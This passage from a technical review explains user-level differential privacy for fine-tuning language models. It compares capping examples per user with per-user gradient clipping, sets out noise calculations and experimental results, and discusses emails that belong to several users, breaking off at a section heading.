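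With Gaussian noise, the best limit also depends on how each user's emails are spread over the topics, because the method limits the Euclidean length of the user's counts. A user above the limit has a weight of 1 if all their emails are on one topic, and √10 if they are spread evenly over ten. Liu and colleagues choose the lowest limit at which these weights total at most about 0.8dσ, where σ is the noise needed for a limit of 1.

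If nobody knows the possible items in advance, as with the words people type, a higher cap also raises the threshold that hides rare items. In this case, Liu and colleagues prove only that their method is within a logarithmic factor of the best cap. They tested it on the 1,000 most common words in a collection of tweets, at ε = 1. The relative error was 12.5% with the best cap, 27% with a cap at the 90% quantile and 59% with a cap at the median.

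When estimating a mean, a method can limit a user's contribution by narrowing the range of their values instead of discarding examples. Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, seek the method with the smallest worst-case error over all datasets, without assuming that examples are independent or that users resemble one another. Suppose every value lies between 0 and 1, and let T be the number of examples from the user at rank 2/ε, rounded up. Users with at most T examples keep their values. For a user with m > T examples, the method moves each value into an interval of width T/m centred on ½. If T is 10 and a user has 40 examples, the interval runs from 0.375 to 0.625, so the user can change the sum by at most 10, the same as under a cap of 10 examples.

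Moving values towards the middle reduces accuracy by at most half as much as dropping the excess examples, which is why the rank is 2/ε instead of 1/ε. With fewer than 2/ε users, ignoring the data and publishing ½ gives the lowest worst-case error. Rameshwar and Tandon report that their method also had much lower average error than the method of *Bounding User Contributions* on independent samples, for selected dataset sizes. However, they assume that everyone's number of examples is public, which would be hard to accept for hospital visits, where the number itself is sensitive.

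*Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) proposed keeping all examples and giving those of heavy users less weight. If the limit is 10 and a user has 40 examples, each counts as a quarter of an example. The noise is the same as with a cap of 10, but the average uses more data. For estimating a mean, the variance with the best cap is at most four times the variance with the best weights. For linear regression in which only the labels are private, the gap can be arbitrarily large, because some examples are more informative than others and a cap ignores this. These results assume that example counts are public and that all users draw their data from the same distribution, so they don't cover the bias towards light users.

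Better bounding can improve the trade-off but not eliminate it. Northeastern University's *A Bias-Variance-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* summarises a proof that no algorithm for estimating a mean can have low bias, low variance and low privacy loss all at once for arbitrary distributions.

### From averages to trained models

For an average or a model, the noise depends on a capped user's share of the pool. Let n_k = Σ min(n_u, k) be the number of examples that survive the cap. A user at the cap then has a share of k/n_k. *Bounding User Contributions* bounds how much worse a privately trained model can be than the best model of its kind. For one standard private learning method, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound has three parts:

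- a bias of √(1 − R(k)), where R(k) is the retained fraction;
- a sampling error of 1/√n_k, which reflects the size of the pool;
- an error from the privacy noise of (k/(ε · n_k))².

The bias term assumes that users may differ greatly. A more precise version shrinks as users become more alike and is zero if their data all follow the same distribution. The noise term doesn't depend on k as long as every user has at least k examples, because k/n_k is then 1/N. It grows with k once some users have fewer than k examples, because each user at the cap then contributes a larger share of the total.

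In simulations with very uneven contributions and ε = 1, the best cap reduced the contributions of only two to eight users, and much of the error remained. Each user contributes a fixed share of the data in these simulations, so collecting more data does not shrink the heaviest users' shares. A company must either add enough noise to hide those shares or cut them and accept the bias. *Bounding User Contributions* calls this the "cost of privacy" and suggests, without proof, that no method can avoid it in general. If a company grows by attracting new users, each user's share falls, so the company can gradually raise the cap and reduce both the bias and the effect of the noise.

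### Noise in DP-SGD at a fixed batch size

The same share determines the noise in DP-SGD. If batches contain B examples on average, each example enters with probability B/n_k, so the expected number of a capped user's examples in a batch is

k · B/n_k.

If all N users reach the cap k, each contributes B/N examples to a batch on average, whatever k is. A higher cap gives each user more examples but makes each example less likely to enter a batch. The effects on privacy almost cancel, but not exactly, because a user with several examples can have two or more in the same batch.

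Charles and colleagues calculated the noise for 1,024 users with 32 examples each, batches of 64 and 1,000 steps, and found that the cap had almost no effect on the noise. With a cap of 16, a user has two or more examples in the same batch in about two of the 1,000 steps. A cap of 16 therefore allows training on 16 times as many examples as a cap of 1, with nearly the same noise.

The number of examples per user varies much more among the 1,000 users from the earlier example. The table shows the results for B = 100. The noise multipliers come from a normal approximation, assuming 1,000 steps and a Gaussian DP guarantee of μ = 1.

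| Cap k | Examples in the pool | Expected examples of a capped user per batch | Noise multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 0.18 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 0.53 | 17 |
| 100 | 10,900 | 0.92 | 29 |

Raising the cap from 1 to 2 adds only 10% to the pool but requires 80% more noise, because 900 users have only one example each. Raising it from 10 to 100 is a better tradeoff, since the pool grows almost sixfold and the noise by about three quarters. If all 1,000 users had 100 examples each, the same approximation would give a multiplier of 3.24 at k = 1 and 3.26 at k = 100.

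Ponomareva and colleagues write that a larger cap does not require more noise if the batch size and number of steps are fixed. This is nearly true for the even population but badly wrong for the uneven one.

We can also bound the extra noise without knowing the whole distribution. If a fraction f of users reach the cap, the pool contains at least f · kN examples, so a capped user's expected number per batch is at most B/(fN). At the median, at least half of the users reach the cap, so the expected number is at most twice its minimum of B/N. This limits the extra noise to roughly a factor of two, which is a good reason to consider the median, but the same argument applies to other caps. A cap that only a quarter of users reach limits the factor to roughly four and may keep far more data.

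This assumes that the company fixes the number of steps. If it instead fixes the number of passes through the pool, a higher cap means more steps and more noise. When everyone reaches the cap k and the noise is large, the noise multiplier grows roughly in proportion to √k, so raising the cap from 2 to 10 would more than double it. A company comparing caps should hold the batch size and the number of steps constant, or it will confuse the effect of the cap with that of longer training.

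### What the language-model experiments found

Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model with many different caps, keeping the number of steps fixed for each dataset. At ε = 4, the best caps were about 128 for Stack Overflow and 16 for CC-News across a range of computing budgets. The median Stack Overflow account has 183 examples and the median CC-News domain has 16, so Charles and colleagues recommend setting the cap at the median number of examples per user. Similar caps worked at ε = 1, 16 and 64.

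Very low and very high caps did worse, but a range of caps between them worked well, so a company does not need to find the exact optimum. On CC-News at ε = 4, the plotted losses for all caps and computing budgets span only about 0.1, or a difference of about 10% in perplexity.

Two details of the CC-News experiment may have affected its best cap. Charles and colleagues calculated the noise as if the dataset had ten times its actual number of domains, so training with only the actual number would require more noise. Their test set also has at most 32 articles per domain, so keeping more training data from the largest domains does little to improve the test score. The Stack Overflow result has neither problem.

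Chua and colleagues varied the cap on Enron and BookSum. The table gives the perplexity of GPT-2 after fine-tuning.

| Cap k | Enron, ε = 1 | Enron, ε = 3 | Enron, ε = 8 | BookSum, ε = 1 | BookSum, ε = 3 | BookSum, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.67 | 32.01 | 30.13 | 27.30 | 27.13 | 27.08 |
| 5 | 34.26 | 30.92 | 28.74 | 27.34 | 27.15 | 27.05 |
| 10 | 35.23 | 31.45 | 28.51 | 27.31 | 27.15 | 27.00 |
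| 20 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 27.54 | 27.22 | 27.07 |
| 50 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 27.49 | 29.68 | 27.22 |

On Enron, a cap of 5 was best at ε = 1 and 3, and a cap of 10 was best at ε = 8. Since 10 was the highest cap tested on this dataset, the best cap at ε = 8 could be higher. This trend agrees with the theory for totals, where a larger ε means less noise, so the company can keep more data.

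BookSum shows the same tendency, with k = 2 best at ε = 1 and 3 and k = 10 best at ε = 8, but the differences are tiny. The paper reports perplexities of both 27.31 and 27.45 for what appears to be the same setting, k = 10 and ε = 1, and that gap is larger than any difference between caps of 2, 5 and 10 on this dataset. The 29.68 at k = 50 is also suspicious, because the run at ε = 1 did better despite having more noise. Results for larger GPT-2 models provide somewhat clearer evidence against very high caps. At ε = 1, raising the cap from 2 to 50 increased perplexity from 21.83 to 22.87 for the medium model and from 19.28 to 20.04 for the large one.

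### How well the median rule holds up

The Enron results contradict the median rule. The median, 2, was too low a cap and gave the worst perplexity at every ε, 1.1 to 1.6 points above the best. On BookSum, the median of 28.5 records may be too high. The best caps there were between 2 and 10, though perplexity with a cap of 20 was at most about a quarter of a point above the best.

This test is confounded because Chua and colleagues filled every user's quota with repeated examples. Raising the cap therefore left each user's share of a batch unchanged, whereas with ordinary capping it would increase some users' share. Their longer training at higher caps may also explain why low caps did better at small ε. With ordinary capping and a fixed number of steps, the best caps might be different.

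Still, a plausible reason for the failure on Enron is that the mean is more than six times the median, so a cap at the median discards at least 85% of the data. On Stack Overflow, the mean is about 397 examples, only about twice the median. The median is likely to be too low when most people contribute almost nothing and a sizeable minority contribute a lot.

Later work has not settled whether to use the median. In their July 2026 survey, Ponomareva and colleagues still suggest it and add that a company can tune the cap like any other training setting, but they report no new comparison of caps. Rameshwar and Tandon's 2025 result concerns averages, and its cut-off depends on ε rather than being a fixed quantile. Charles and colleagues caution that their rule may not work in other settings. Two datasets support the median and at least one counts against it, so it is a reasonable starting point,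 but a company should also try caps several times higher if the mean is far above the median.

### Keeping the choice private

The number of examples each person has is private, so a company cannot compute the median directly from the data and use it as the cap. If it did, one person could change which of other people's examples enter the pool, as with deduplication across users. For example, if adding Alice moves the median on Enron from 2 to 3, every other sender with at least three emails contributes one more, and up to about 9,000 additional emails enter the pool.

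The simplest solution is to fix the cap before looking at the data, for example from experience with a similar product or from a public dataset. Otherwise, the company can estimate the median with DP. It could sort senders into 14 groups by their number of emails (1, 2, 3–4, 5–8 and so on, up to 8,192) and add Laplace noise to the size of each group. Each sender belongs to one group, so noise of scale 10 gives ε = 0.1. With about 18,000 senders, this noise will rarely move the median to another group. If training has ε = 4, basic composition gives a total of 4.1.

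The company can use the same noisy counts to choose a better cap than the median. The counts give a rough estimate of the pool size n_k for each cap, and from this the company can calculate the retained fraction and the required noise without using the data again.

The optimal cap for a total is harder to estimate, because at ε = 0.1 it depends on the tenth most prolific user, and noise of scale 10 can hide ten people completely. For histograms with an unknown list of items, Liu and colleagues instead estimate the error for each possible cap and choose a cap at random, strongly favoring those with low estimates. This *exponential mechanism* used an ε of 0.1, in addition to the ε of 1 for the histogram. On the 1,000 most common words in the tweets, the relative error was 14.8%, close to the 12.5% for the best cap. On the 100 most common words, it was 2.9%, compared with 0.8% for the best cap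 and 60% for a cap at the exact median.

No such formula predicts the error of a language model, so the cap has to be found by trial and error. In 2019, *Bounding User Contributions* left open the problem of choosing a cap privately for learning. Training a model at each of five caps and keeping the best one uses the private data five times. If every run has ε = 4, basic composition gives a total of 20, although more careful accounting may lower it. A company can avoid this additional privacy loss by comparing caps on public data with a similar spread of examples per user, then training once on the private data.

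## Clipping each user's gradient instead of discarding examples

A cap on examples per user is hard to choose because it determines both how much noise training needs and which examples the model can learn from. Per-user clipping largely separates these two effects by limiting how far each person's emails can move the model in one training step. The company can therefore keep every email, and the noise doesn't depend on how many each person wrote.

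### One step of per-user clipping

The method is DP-SGD with users in place of examples. Each training step has four parts.

1. **Sampling.** Each of the N users enters the batch independently with probability M/N, where M is the average number of users per batch.
2. **Drawing examples.** For each user in the batch, the algorithm draws up to G of that user's examples at random. It draws again every time the user enters a batch.
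3. **Averaging and clipping.** It computes the gradients of these examples, averages them, and shrinks the average to length C if it is longer.
4. **Noise and update.** It adds up the clipped averages and continues as in ordinary DP-SGD, but divides the noisy sum by M.

With about 18,000 Enron senders, M = 180 and G = 10, the sender with 5,049 emails appears in about one batch in a hundred. Over 2,000 steps, the model trains on about 196 different emails from this sender, the same number as if each sender were capped at 10 emails and those emails were redrawn at every step.

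Removing Alice removes at most one clipped average from the sum, so the sum changes by at most C whether she wrote two emails or five thousand. Removing one example in ordinary DP-SGD has the same bound. The standard accounting therefore applies with sampling probability M/N and gives a user-level ε directly. Group privacy is not needed because each user contributes at most one term to the sum. Charles and colleagues obtain the exact guarantee by setting k = 1 in their theorem for capped DP-SGD.

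G does not appear in this guarantee, so a company can draw more examples per user without adding noise, as long as it keeps M and the number of steps the same. The only drawback is more computing time.

However, users with few examples lose the stronger guarantee they have under an example cap. With a cap of 10, someone with one email has a stronger guarantee than someone with ten. Per-user clipping gives both the same guarantee, because the gradient of a single email can reach length C on its own. It also gives every user the same chance of entering a batch and limits every user's gradient to the same length. The most prolific Enron sender wrote 2% of the emails but supplies only one in 18,000 of the per-user averages. Per-user clipping therefore keeps all the data available but still shifts the training mixture towards users with few examples.

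Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 for federated learning, in which phones train a shared model without sending their raw data to a server. In one version, each phone computes an average gradient, which the algorithm clips. In the other, each phone takes several training steps on its own data, and the algorithm clips the total change in the weights. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) adapts the second version to training with correlated noise.

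Federated learning suits a user-level guarantee because each phone usually holds one person's data. But the server cannot choose phones at random because, as Ponomareva and colleagues explain, phones take part only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Current systems therefore use correlated noise instead of relying on amplification by sampling. A data centre, by contrast, holds all the data and can sample users freely.

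### Why averaging can reduce the noise

Suppose the gradient of a single email has length at most L. If all of Alice's gradients point in the same direction, their average can also have length L. If she has G gradients of length L at right angles to one another, their average has length L/√G, because averaging shrinks the parts they don't share. If this holds for every user, the company can lower the clipping norm from L to L/√G without changing any user's average, which reduces the noise by the same factor.

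Charles and colleagues compare the two methods at equal compute, meaning that both process B gradients per step on average. Per-user clipping then has only M = B/G users in a batch, so it divides its noise by a smaller number. Write σ_cap and σ_user for the two noise multipliers and L_G for the largest length of a user's average. The noise in the update has these standard deviations:

- capped DP-SGD: σ_cap · L/B
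- per-user clipping: σ_user · L_G/M = G · σ_user · L_G/B

Per-user clipping therefore adds less noise if G · σ_user · L_G is smaller than σ_cap · L.

For example, suppose 1,000 users have ten emails each, and training runs for 1,000 steps with 1,000 gradients per step. Both methods use all ten emails, so each email or user has a 10% chance of entering each batch. The noise multipliers again come from the normal approximation with μ = 1.

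| Method | Noise multiplier | Clipping norm | Divided by | Noise in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped DP-SGD | 31.7 | L | 1,000 emails | 0.0317 L |
| Per-user clipping, gradients in the same direction | 3.24 | L | 100 users | 0.0324 L |
| Per-user clipping, gradients at right angles | 3.24 | 0.32 L | 100 users | 0.0102 L |

Per-user clipping adds about 2% more noise than capping if each user's gradients all point in the same direction, but less than a third as much noise as capping if they are at right angles to one another. Real gradients lie between these cases, so the benefit depends on how varied each user's writing is.

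The benefit also depends on how much computing is available. When the noise is large, σ_cap grows roughly in proportion to the batch size, so dividing by the batch size cancels the growth. In the example, the noise in capped DP-SGD's update would be nearly the same with 100 gradients per step as with 1,000. Per-user clipping reaches a similar limit as M grows, but the company can then use additional computing to increase G, which reduces the norms of the averaged gradients and allows a lower clipping norm.

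A small ε favours per-user clipping for a related reason. At a fixed budget, drawing ten emails per user instead of one leaves a tenth as many users in each batch. If ε is small, σ_user falls almost in proportion to the number of users, so having fewer users does little harm. If ε is large, σ_user falls more slowly, and the loss from fewer users can outweigh the gain from shorter averages.

Charles and colleagues calculated the noise for 1,024 users with 32 examples each. Capping examples per user added less noise in nearly all settings when the gradients pointed in the same direction, but per-user clipping often added less when they were at right angles, especially at small ε or with a large computing budget.

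They also tested both methods on a synthetic task, estimating an average in 32 dimensions from 256 users with 16 data points each. Even with one data point per sampled user, per-user clipping was about as good as capping or better in every setting. Drawing more points per user helped when ε was small, the computing budget was large or each user's data varied widely.

### The conjecture about noise multipliers

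In the worst case for per-user clipping, averaging does not shorten the gradients at all. Charles and colleagues conjecture that capping is then never noisier if both methods use all K examples of each user and have the same sampling probability. In symbols, the conjecture is

σ_cap ≤ K · σ_user

for every ε, δ, K, sampling probability and number of steps. In the example with ten emails per user, σ_cap is 31.7 and K · σ_user is 32.4.

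This is expected because capping spreads out Alice's influence. Per-user clipping includes either all ten of her emails in a batch or none, whereas capping samples each email independently, so all ten enter together with probability only 10⁻¹⁰. Both methods include an average of one of her emails per batch, but doubling the size of a shift more than doubles the privacy loss, so rare large shifts are worse for privacy than frequent small ones.

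Charles and colleagues prove a weaker statement using the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and has an adjustable order. They compare the output of one training step with and without Alice's data. For every whole-number order above 1, the divergence under capping with noise multiplier Kσ is no larger than under per-user clipping with multiplier σ. Bounds on the Rényi divergence add up over steps, so this result extends to a whole training run.

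The proof does not cover non-integer orders or the opposite comparison, from the output without Alice to the output with her, so it does not settle the conjecture for (ε, δ)-DP, although the paper's numerical results support it. If the conjecture is true, per-user clipping can add less noise in this setting only when averaging shortens the gradients. It would have no noise advantage for people who send nearly the same email every day.

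### Stack Overflow and CC-News at equal compute

Charles and colleagues tested whether these differences in noise matter for a language model. They trained a 350-million-parameter model without DP on public web pages, after removing near-duplicates of the fine-tuning data and all pages from the websites that data came from. They then fine-tuned it privately for 10,000 steps on Stack Overflow and 2,000 steps on CC-News, using 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 gradients per step. For capped DP-SGD, they set the cap at the median number of examples per user. They tuned the learning rate and clipping norm for both methods.

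On Stack Overflow, per-user clipping did at least as well as capping at every ε and every computing budget. Its advantage was largest at small ε and with a large budget, as the noise calculations predict. On CC-News, per-user clipping did better in many but not all settings. Both methods always improved on the model without fine-tuning.

The published accounts differ on when capping was better on CC-News. The 2024 paper reports that per-user clipping did better there, especially when ε was small or the compute budget was large. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, a blog post about the paper's later version, write that per-user clipping did better except in cases that needed more privacy or used little compute. The two accounts agree about compute but contradict each other about privacy. The 2024 version fits the noise analysis better, so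 the blog post may be mistaken, but a company that needs a small ε should not rely on the CC-News result alone.

The number of users also affects how the two methods compare. Charles and colleagues kept the CC-News data the same but calculated the noise for ε = 4 as if the data came from 7,417, 74,170 or 741,700 domains. Capping benefited more than per-user clipping from an increase in domains, but less from a larger computing budget. A company with many users and little computing power therefore has less reason to give up capping.

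They also checked whether training on whole users makes a model easier to adapt to individuals. They fine-tuned the Stack Overflow models further on half of each test user's examples and tested them on the other half. Both models improved by about the same amount.

Per-user clipping also requires tuning how the compute budget is split between more users and more examples per user. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, the best strategy was to increase the number of users to 512 before drawing more than one example from each. Earlier federated experiments had drawn 256 examples from each of 1,000 users, but drawing 64 from each of 4,096 users gave a lower loss with nearly the same number of gradients.

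To find a good split without training many models, Charles and colleagues start with one example from each of 32 users. They estimate how much the noise would fall if they doubled either the number of users or the number of examples per user. They choose the doubling that lowers the noise more, then repeat until they reach the budget. For most budgets, this worked as well as a strategy that used the model's actual loss after each possible doubling.

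The procedure needs an estimate of the length of users' averaged gradients. Charles and colleagues estimated it from 128 randomly chosen users. These users' gradient lengths are private information, and the privacy guarantee for training does not cover their use. A company would have to estimate the lengths with DP or use similar public data.

### Enron and BookSum

Chua and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 with 125 million parameters. For capped DP-SGD, they say they used the longest records and the best cap they had found at each ε. For per-user clipping, they joined all of a user's text into one document and drew ten random chunks from it whenever the user entered a batch. They tuned the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and clipping norm, and reported the best perplexity for each method.

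| ε | Enron, capped | Enron, per-user | BookSum, capped | BookSum, per-user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

Per-user clipping has the lower perplexity in seven of the eight comparisons, but by at most 0.2 (less than 1%). Differences this small could come from chance or tuning. The largest gap on BookSum is 0.12, which is smaller than the 0.14 difference between two perplexities the same paper gives for what appears to be one capped setting.

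The Enron result at ε = 8 is also doubtful because the comparison uses a capped perplexity of 28.51, the paper's earlier result for ten randomly chosen emails per sender. Keeping each sender's ten longest emails instead gave 28.23, which is better than the 28.32 for per-user clipping.

Tuning made a much larger difference than the choice of method. Before tuning, per-user clipping with random chunks had a perplexity of 29.87 on Enron at ε = 8, about one and a half points above its tuned result. Chua and colleagues found that capped DP-SGD was more sensitive to the clipping norm than per-user clipping on BookSum. They suggest this is because averaged gradients vary less in length than single ones. If a company can afford only a few training runs, this sensitivity may matter more than a difference of 0.1 in perplexity.

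A second set of runs on Enron, which used a different recipe for private fine-tuning, supports per-user clipping somewhat more strongly. Perplexity with per-user clipping was lower by 0.23 at ε = 1, 0.32 at ε = 3 and 0.27 at ε = 8, although these margins were still about 1% or less.

The repeated records in the capped runs make the comparison harder to interpret because repeats can hurt or help a private model. They also give all senders equal weight, much as per-user clipping does, so the comparison leaves out one of the main practical differences between the methods. Ordinary capping could therefore have done better or worse than these runs did.

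The Stack Overflow results are the best evidence for per-user clipping, because Charles and colleagues used far more data there and gave both methods the same number of gradients. The Enron and BookSum results mainly show that capping examples per user can perform almost as well as per-user clipping.

### How much a user's extra examples can help in theory

Under group privacy, additional examples from each user don't reduce the privacy noise added to an average. Suppose n users each supply m values between 0 and 1. An example-level algorithm can add noise of scale 1/(nmε) to the average of all nm values. To protect users through group privacy, it has to run at ε/m, which raises the noise to 1/(nε). This noise doesn't depend on m, so supplying more values per user reduces only the ordinary sampling error.

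Levy and colleagues avoid this when users are similar. If everyone's values are independent draws from the same distribution, each user's average will be close to the common mean. With m = 100, the standard deviation of a user's average is at most 0.05. Their method privately finds a narrow interval that contains most users' averages and moves any average outside it to the nearest edge. One user can then change the result only in proportion to the interval's width, which shrinks as 1/√m. They extend the method to gradients and prove that for several kinds of learning problem, the error added by privacy also falls as 1/√m.

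Adding users still helps more than collecting more examples from the same users. Quadrupling the number of users cuts the additional error to a quarter, while quadrupling the examples per user only halves it. If users' distributions can differ arbitrarily, more examples per user do not reduce the privacy error at all. Levy and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of users, some error remains even if each user supplies infinitely many examples.

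Per-user clipping has only part of this advantage. It clips each user's average gradient towards zero, so the clipping norm has to be large enough to cover both the part of the gradient that all users share and the differences between them. The method of Levy and colleagues first finds the common centre of the averages, then adds noise in proportion only to their spread around it.

The generic conversion by Ghazi and colleagues also reduces the number of users needed by a factor of about √m for many tasks, and it doesn't require gradients. It works when each user has only a few examples. An earlier conversion by Mark Bun and colleagues required roughly n² examples from each user, where n is the total number the example-level algorithm needs. A task that needs 1,000 examples would therefore require about a million per user.

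The saving shrinks at small ε because the bound on the number of users includes an additional factor of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, this factor is ten, which cancels the whole saving from having 100 examples per user. Ghazi and colleagues say that this dependence on ε is not optimal. The method is also too slow for language models.

In 2024, Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu proposed a method closer to practical training. At each step, it averages each user's gradients and privately tests whether most of these averages lie within a distance τ of one another. If they do, it removes outliers and adds noise proportional to τ rather than to the clipping norm C. If they don't, it stops. Asi and Liu proved that the method achieves the best possible error for a class of convex problems when all examples are independent draws from one distribution.

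Chua, Liu and colleagues checked whether the condition holds for GPT-2 on Enron and BookSum. For most settings, the method would need less noise than ordinary per-user clipping only if τ were below about a tenth of the clipping norm C. They found that the distance between users' averages was about equal to C. With a τ that small, the algorithm would almost certainly stop, and with a τ large enough to pass the test, it would add more noise than ordinary per-user clipping.

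Other methods for convex problems have also been hard to use at scale. Lowy, Liu and Asi (2024) note in *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* that existing algorithms make restrictive assumptions about how smoothly the error varies and need a number of users that grows polynomially with the number of parameters. Even a small language model has more than a hundred million parameters, and few companies have enough users. Charles and colleagues therefore use a plain average, which is fast on ordinary training hardware but does not come with these optimal error rates.

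### Changes to software and data pipelines

Per-user clipping requires a company to carry user identifiers through its data pipeline, build batches by sampling users, and rewrite the clipping code to work on each user's average gradient. In their July 2026 survey, Ponomareva and colleagues report that no well-known library for DP training offered the method ready to use. Earlier teams had built it by combining TensorFlow Privacy with TensorFlow Federated. Charles and colleagues used Dataset Grouper, a tool for organising data by user, and wrote their training process in FAX, which distributes such computations across many chips.

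Running time is a smaller obstacle. Chua and colleagues timed training steps on Enron with batches of 1,024 on one graphics processor. For the largest GPT-2 model they tested, a step took 62.6 seconds without privacy, 64.8 with capped DP-SGD and 68.5 with per-user clipping. For the smallest model, the two private methods differed by about 1%. The engineering work, which these timings don't include, is probably a bigger obstacle than running time for a company that fine-tunes only occasionally.

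Capping examples per user avoids this work because it leaves the training code unchanged. It can also be used with methods that have no gradients to clip, such as Private Evolution.

Clipping can work without gradients, but unlike capping examples per user, it requires redesigning the algorithm. Ghazi and colleagues redesign the exponential mechanism by limiting how much one user can contribute to each candidate's score. They choose the limit so that it removes little useful information.

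### Uses in 2026

Researchers still use per-user clipping when they write their own training code. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, use part of a private dataset to choose which public data to pretrain on, then fine-tune on the rest. For user-level DP on Enron, they split the data by user, so nobody's emails appear in both parts and the overall guarantee equals that of the weaker stage. Their method lowered perplexity by up to 16%, but this gain came from better pretraining data, so it does not show that per-user clipping is better than capping.

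Chen and colleagues say that group privacy often gives a loose guarantee and that researchers typically obtain user-level guarantees directly. Their criticism about looseness applies to the black-box conversion but not to the exact accounting for capped DP-SGD.

The same idea applies when the privacy unit is not a person. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) protects individual problems in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes correct answers more likely. If the algorithm clipped each answer's gradient separately, removing a problem with eight answers could change the sum by 8C. The method instead combines the answers into one gradient per problem and clips that, so the change is at most C and the number of answers doesn't affect the guarantee.

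They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model at ε = 8. Accuracy was 2.65 percentage points higher on MATH (competition problems) and 3.24 points higher on GSM8K (school problems) than in private training without the reward signal.

This guarantee covers one problem, but a teacher might contribute fifty. Zhao and colleagues note that protecting the person then requires group privacy or user-level accounting. A company could combine the two approaches by clipping the combined gradient of all the answers to a problem and capping the number of problems each person may contribute.

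## Examples that belong to several users

Per-user clipping and the simple cap both assume that each example has one owner. But an email from Alice to Bob and Carol can contain secrets about all three. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a message in which Alice hopes that Bob is recovering well from surgery. If this email counts only towards Alice's cap, the user-level guarantee covers Alice but not Bob. With a cap of 10, 50 colleagues could each contribute 10 emails about Bob's surgery, which would put 500 in the pool without any sender exceeding the cap.

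To protect Bob, the company has to count each email towards the cap of everyone it belongs to. Per-user clipping does not extend to this case because, if an email enters the average gradient of each of its owners, removing Bob's emails changes the averages of everyone he corresponded with, and therefore more than one term in the sum. Capping still works because DP-SGD clips each email separately, and the accounting depends only on how many of Bob's emails are in the pool.

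### Five emails with a cap of 2

Ganesh and colleagues treat users as points and each example as the set of users who own it. This structure is called a hypergraph, and an ordinary graph is the special case in which every set has two members. They illustrate the hypergraph with five emails.

| Email | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Bob |
| 2 | Alice | Bob, Carol |
| 3 | Bob | Dave |
| 4 | Carol | Bob |
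| 5 | Dave | Carol |

Nobody sent more than two emails, so a cap of 2 per sender would keep all five, including four that involve Bob. If recipients count as owners too, emails 1, 4 and 5 are a valid selection because Bob and Carol have two each, and Alice and Dave have one each. Three emails is the maximum, since every email except the fifth involves Bob and only two of his can stay.

The company decides who counts as an owner. This is easy for email, which lists addresses, but for photographs the company would first have to identify the faces. No such rule covers every secret. If Alice writes to Carol about Bob's surgery, Bob is not an owner of the email. Ponomareva and colleagues note that DP protects such secrets less well. For secrets that a small group shares, they suggest audits that plant each secret more times than the cap allows, for example four times the cap.

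### Protecting the contents or the whole user

Ganesh and colleagues chose a guarantee called *fixed-graph DP*. Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same list of examples with the same owners and differ only in the contents of some or all of one user's examples. Someone who has the trained model would therefore learn nearly the same thing if every email Alice sent or received had contained completely different text.

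If the company selects emails based only on their owners, it selects the same positions in the list for both datasets. At most k of these belong to Alice, so the two pools differ in at most k examples, and the accounting for a single-owner cap applies. For their noise calculations, Ganesh and colleagues replace Alice's examples with blanks that have no gradient, which has the same effect on DP-SGD's sum as removing them.

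This proof restricts the selection more than the single-owner proof does. When each email has one owner, the company may keep everyone's longest emails. With shared emails, if Alice's email to Bob were longer, it could replace an email between Bob and Carol, which would make room for another of Carol's emails. The company therefore can't choose emails by length, perplexity or any other property of the text.

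Unlike fixed-graph DP, *node-level DP* hides who wrote to whom and how often. Under this definition, neighbouring datasets differ by the removal of one user and every example that user shares in. The difference may matter little for emails between colleagues, whose contacts are often obvious, but it matters a great deal for messages to a cancer clinic, where Alice may want to keep secret that she wrote at all. Ganesh and colleagues say that a company should still keep the ownership data confidential, even though their guarantee treats it as public.

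### How one user can change everyone's selection

Suppose Bob writes to Carol, Carol to Dave, Dave to Erin, and Erin to Frank. The company applies a cap of 1 and goes through the emails in that order. It keeps Bob's email to Carol, skips Carol's email to Dave because Carol has reached the cap, keeps Dave's email to Erin, and skips Erin's email to Frank.

If an email from Alice to Bob is added to the front of the list, the company keeps it. This uses up Bob's place, so the company skips his email to Carol. Carol still has a free place, so the company keeps her email to Dave, and it also keeps Erin's to Frank. The pools selected with and without Alice's email have no email in common. Aden-Ali, Sealfon and colleagues (2026), in *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections*, use a chain like this to show that adding one person can change a number of selected emails proportional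 to the size of the dataset.

The single-owner proof fixes everyone else's selection before adding Alice, which is impossible when examples have several owners. Group privacy would have to cover the whole chain. This can cause a real leak. If the emails in a very long chain alternated between English and French, someone could tell whether Alice was in the data from the language the model learned.

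Real correspondence does not look like this, and Ganesh and colleagues rely on that in defending the weaker guarantee. First, they argue that protecting the contents of every email a person shares in is already substantial. Second, they argue that selection does not use the text and training does not use the ownership information, so node-level privacy can fail only if the text is correlated with the pattern of ownership, and they describe the only such failures they know of as "extremely brittle".

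They leave open whether a node-level method can be as accurate and efficient as theirs, and whether anyone could carry out a useful attack on capped training with realistic data. They think such an attack is quite unlikely. That seems reasonable for ordinary email, but it is a judgment about attackers, and DP is meant to make such judgments unnecessary.

### Node-level methods from 2026

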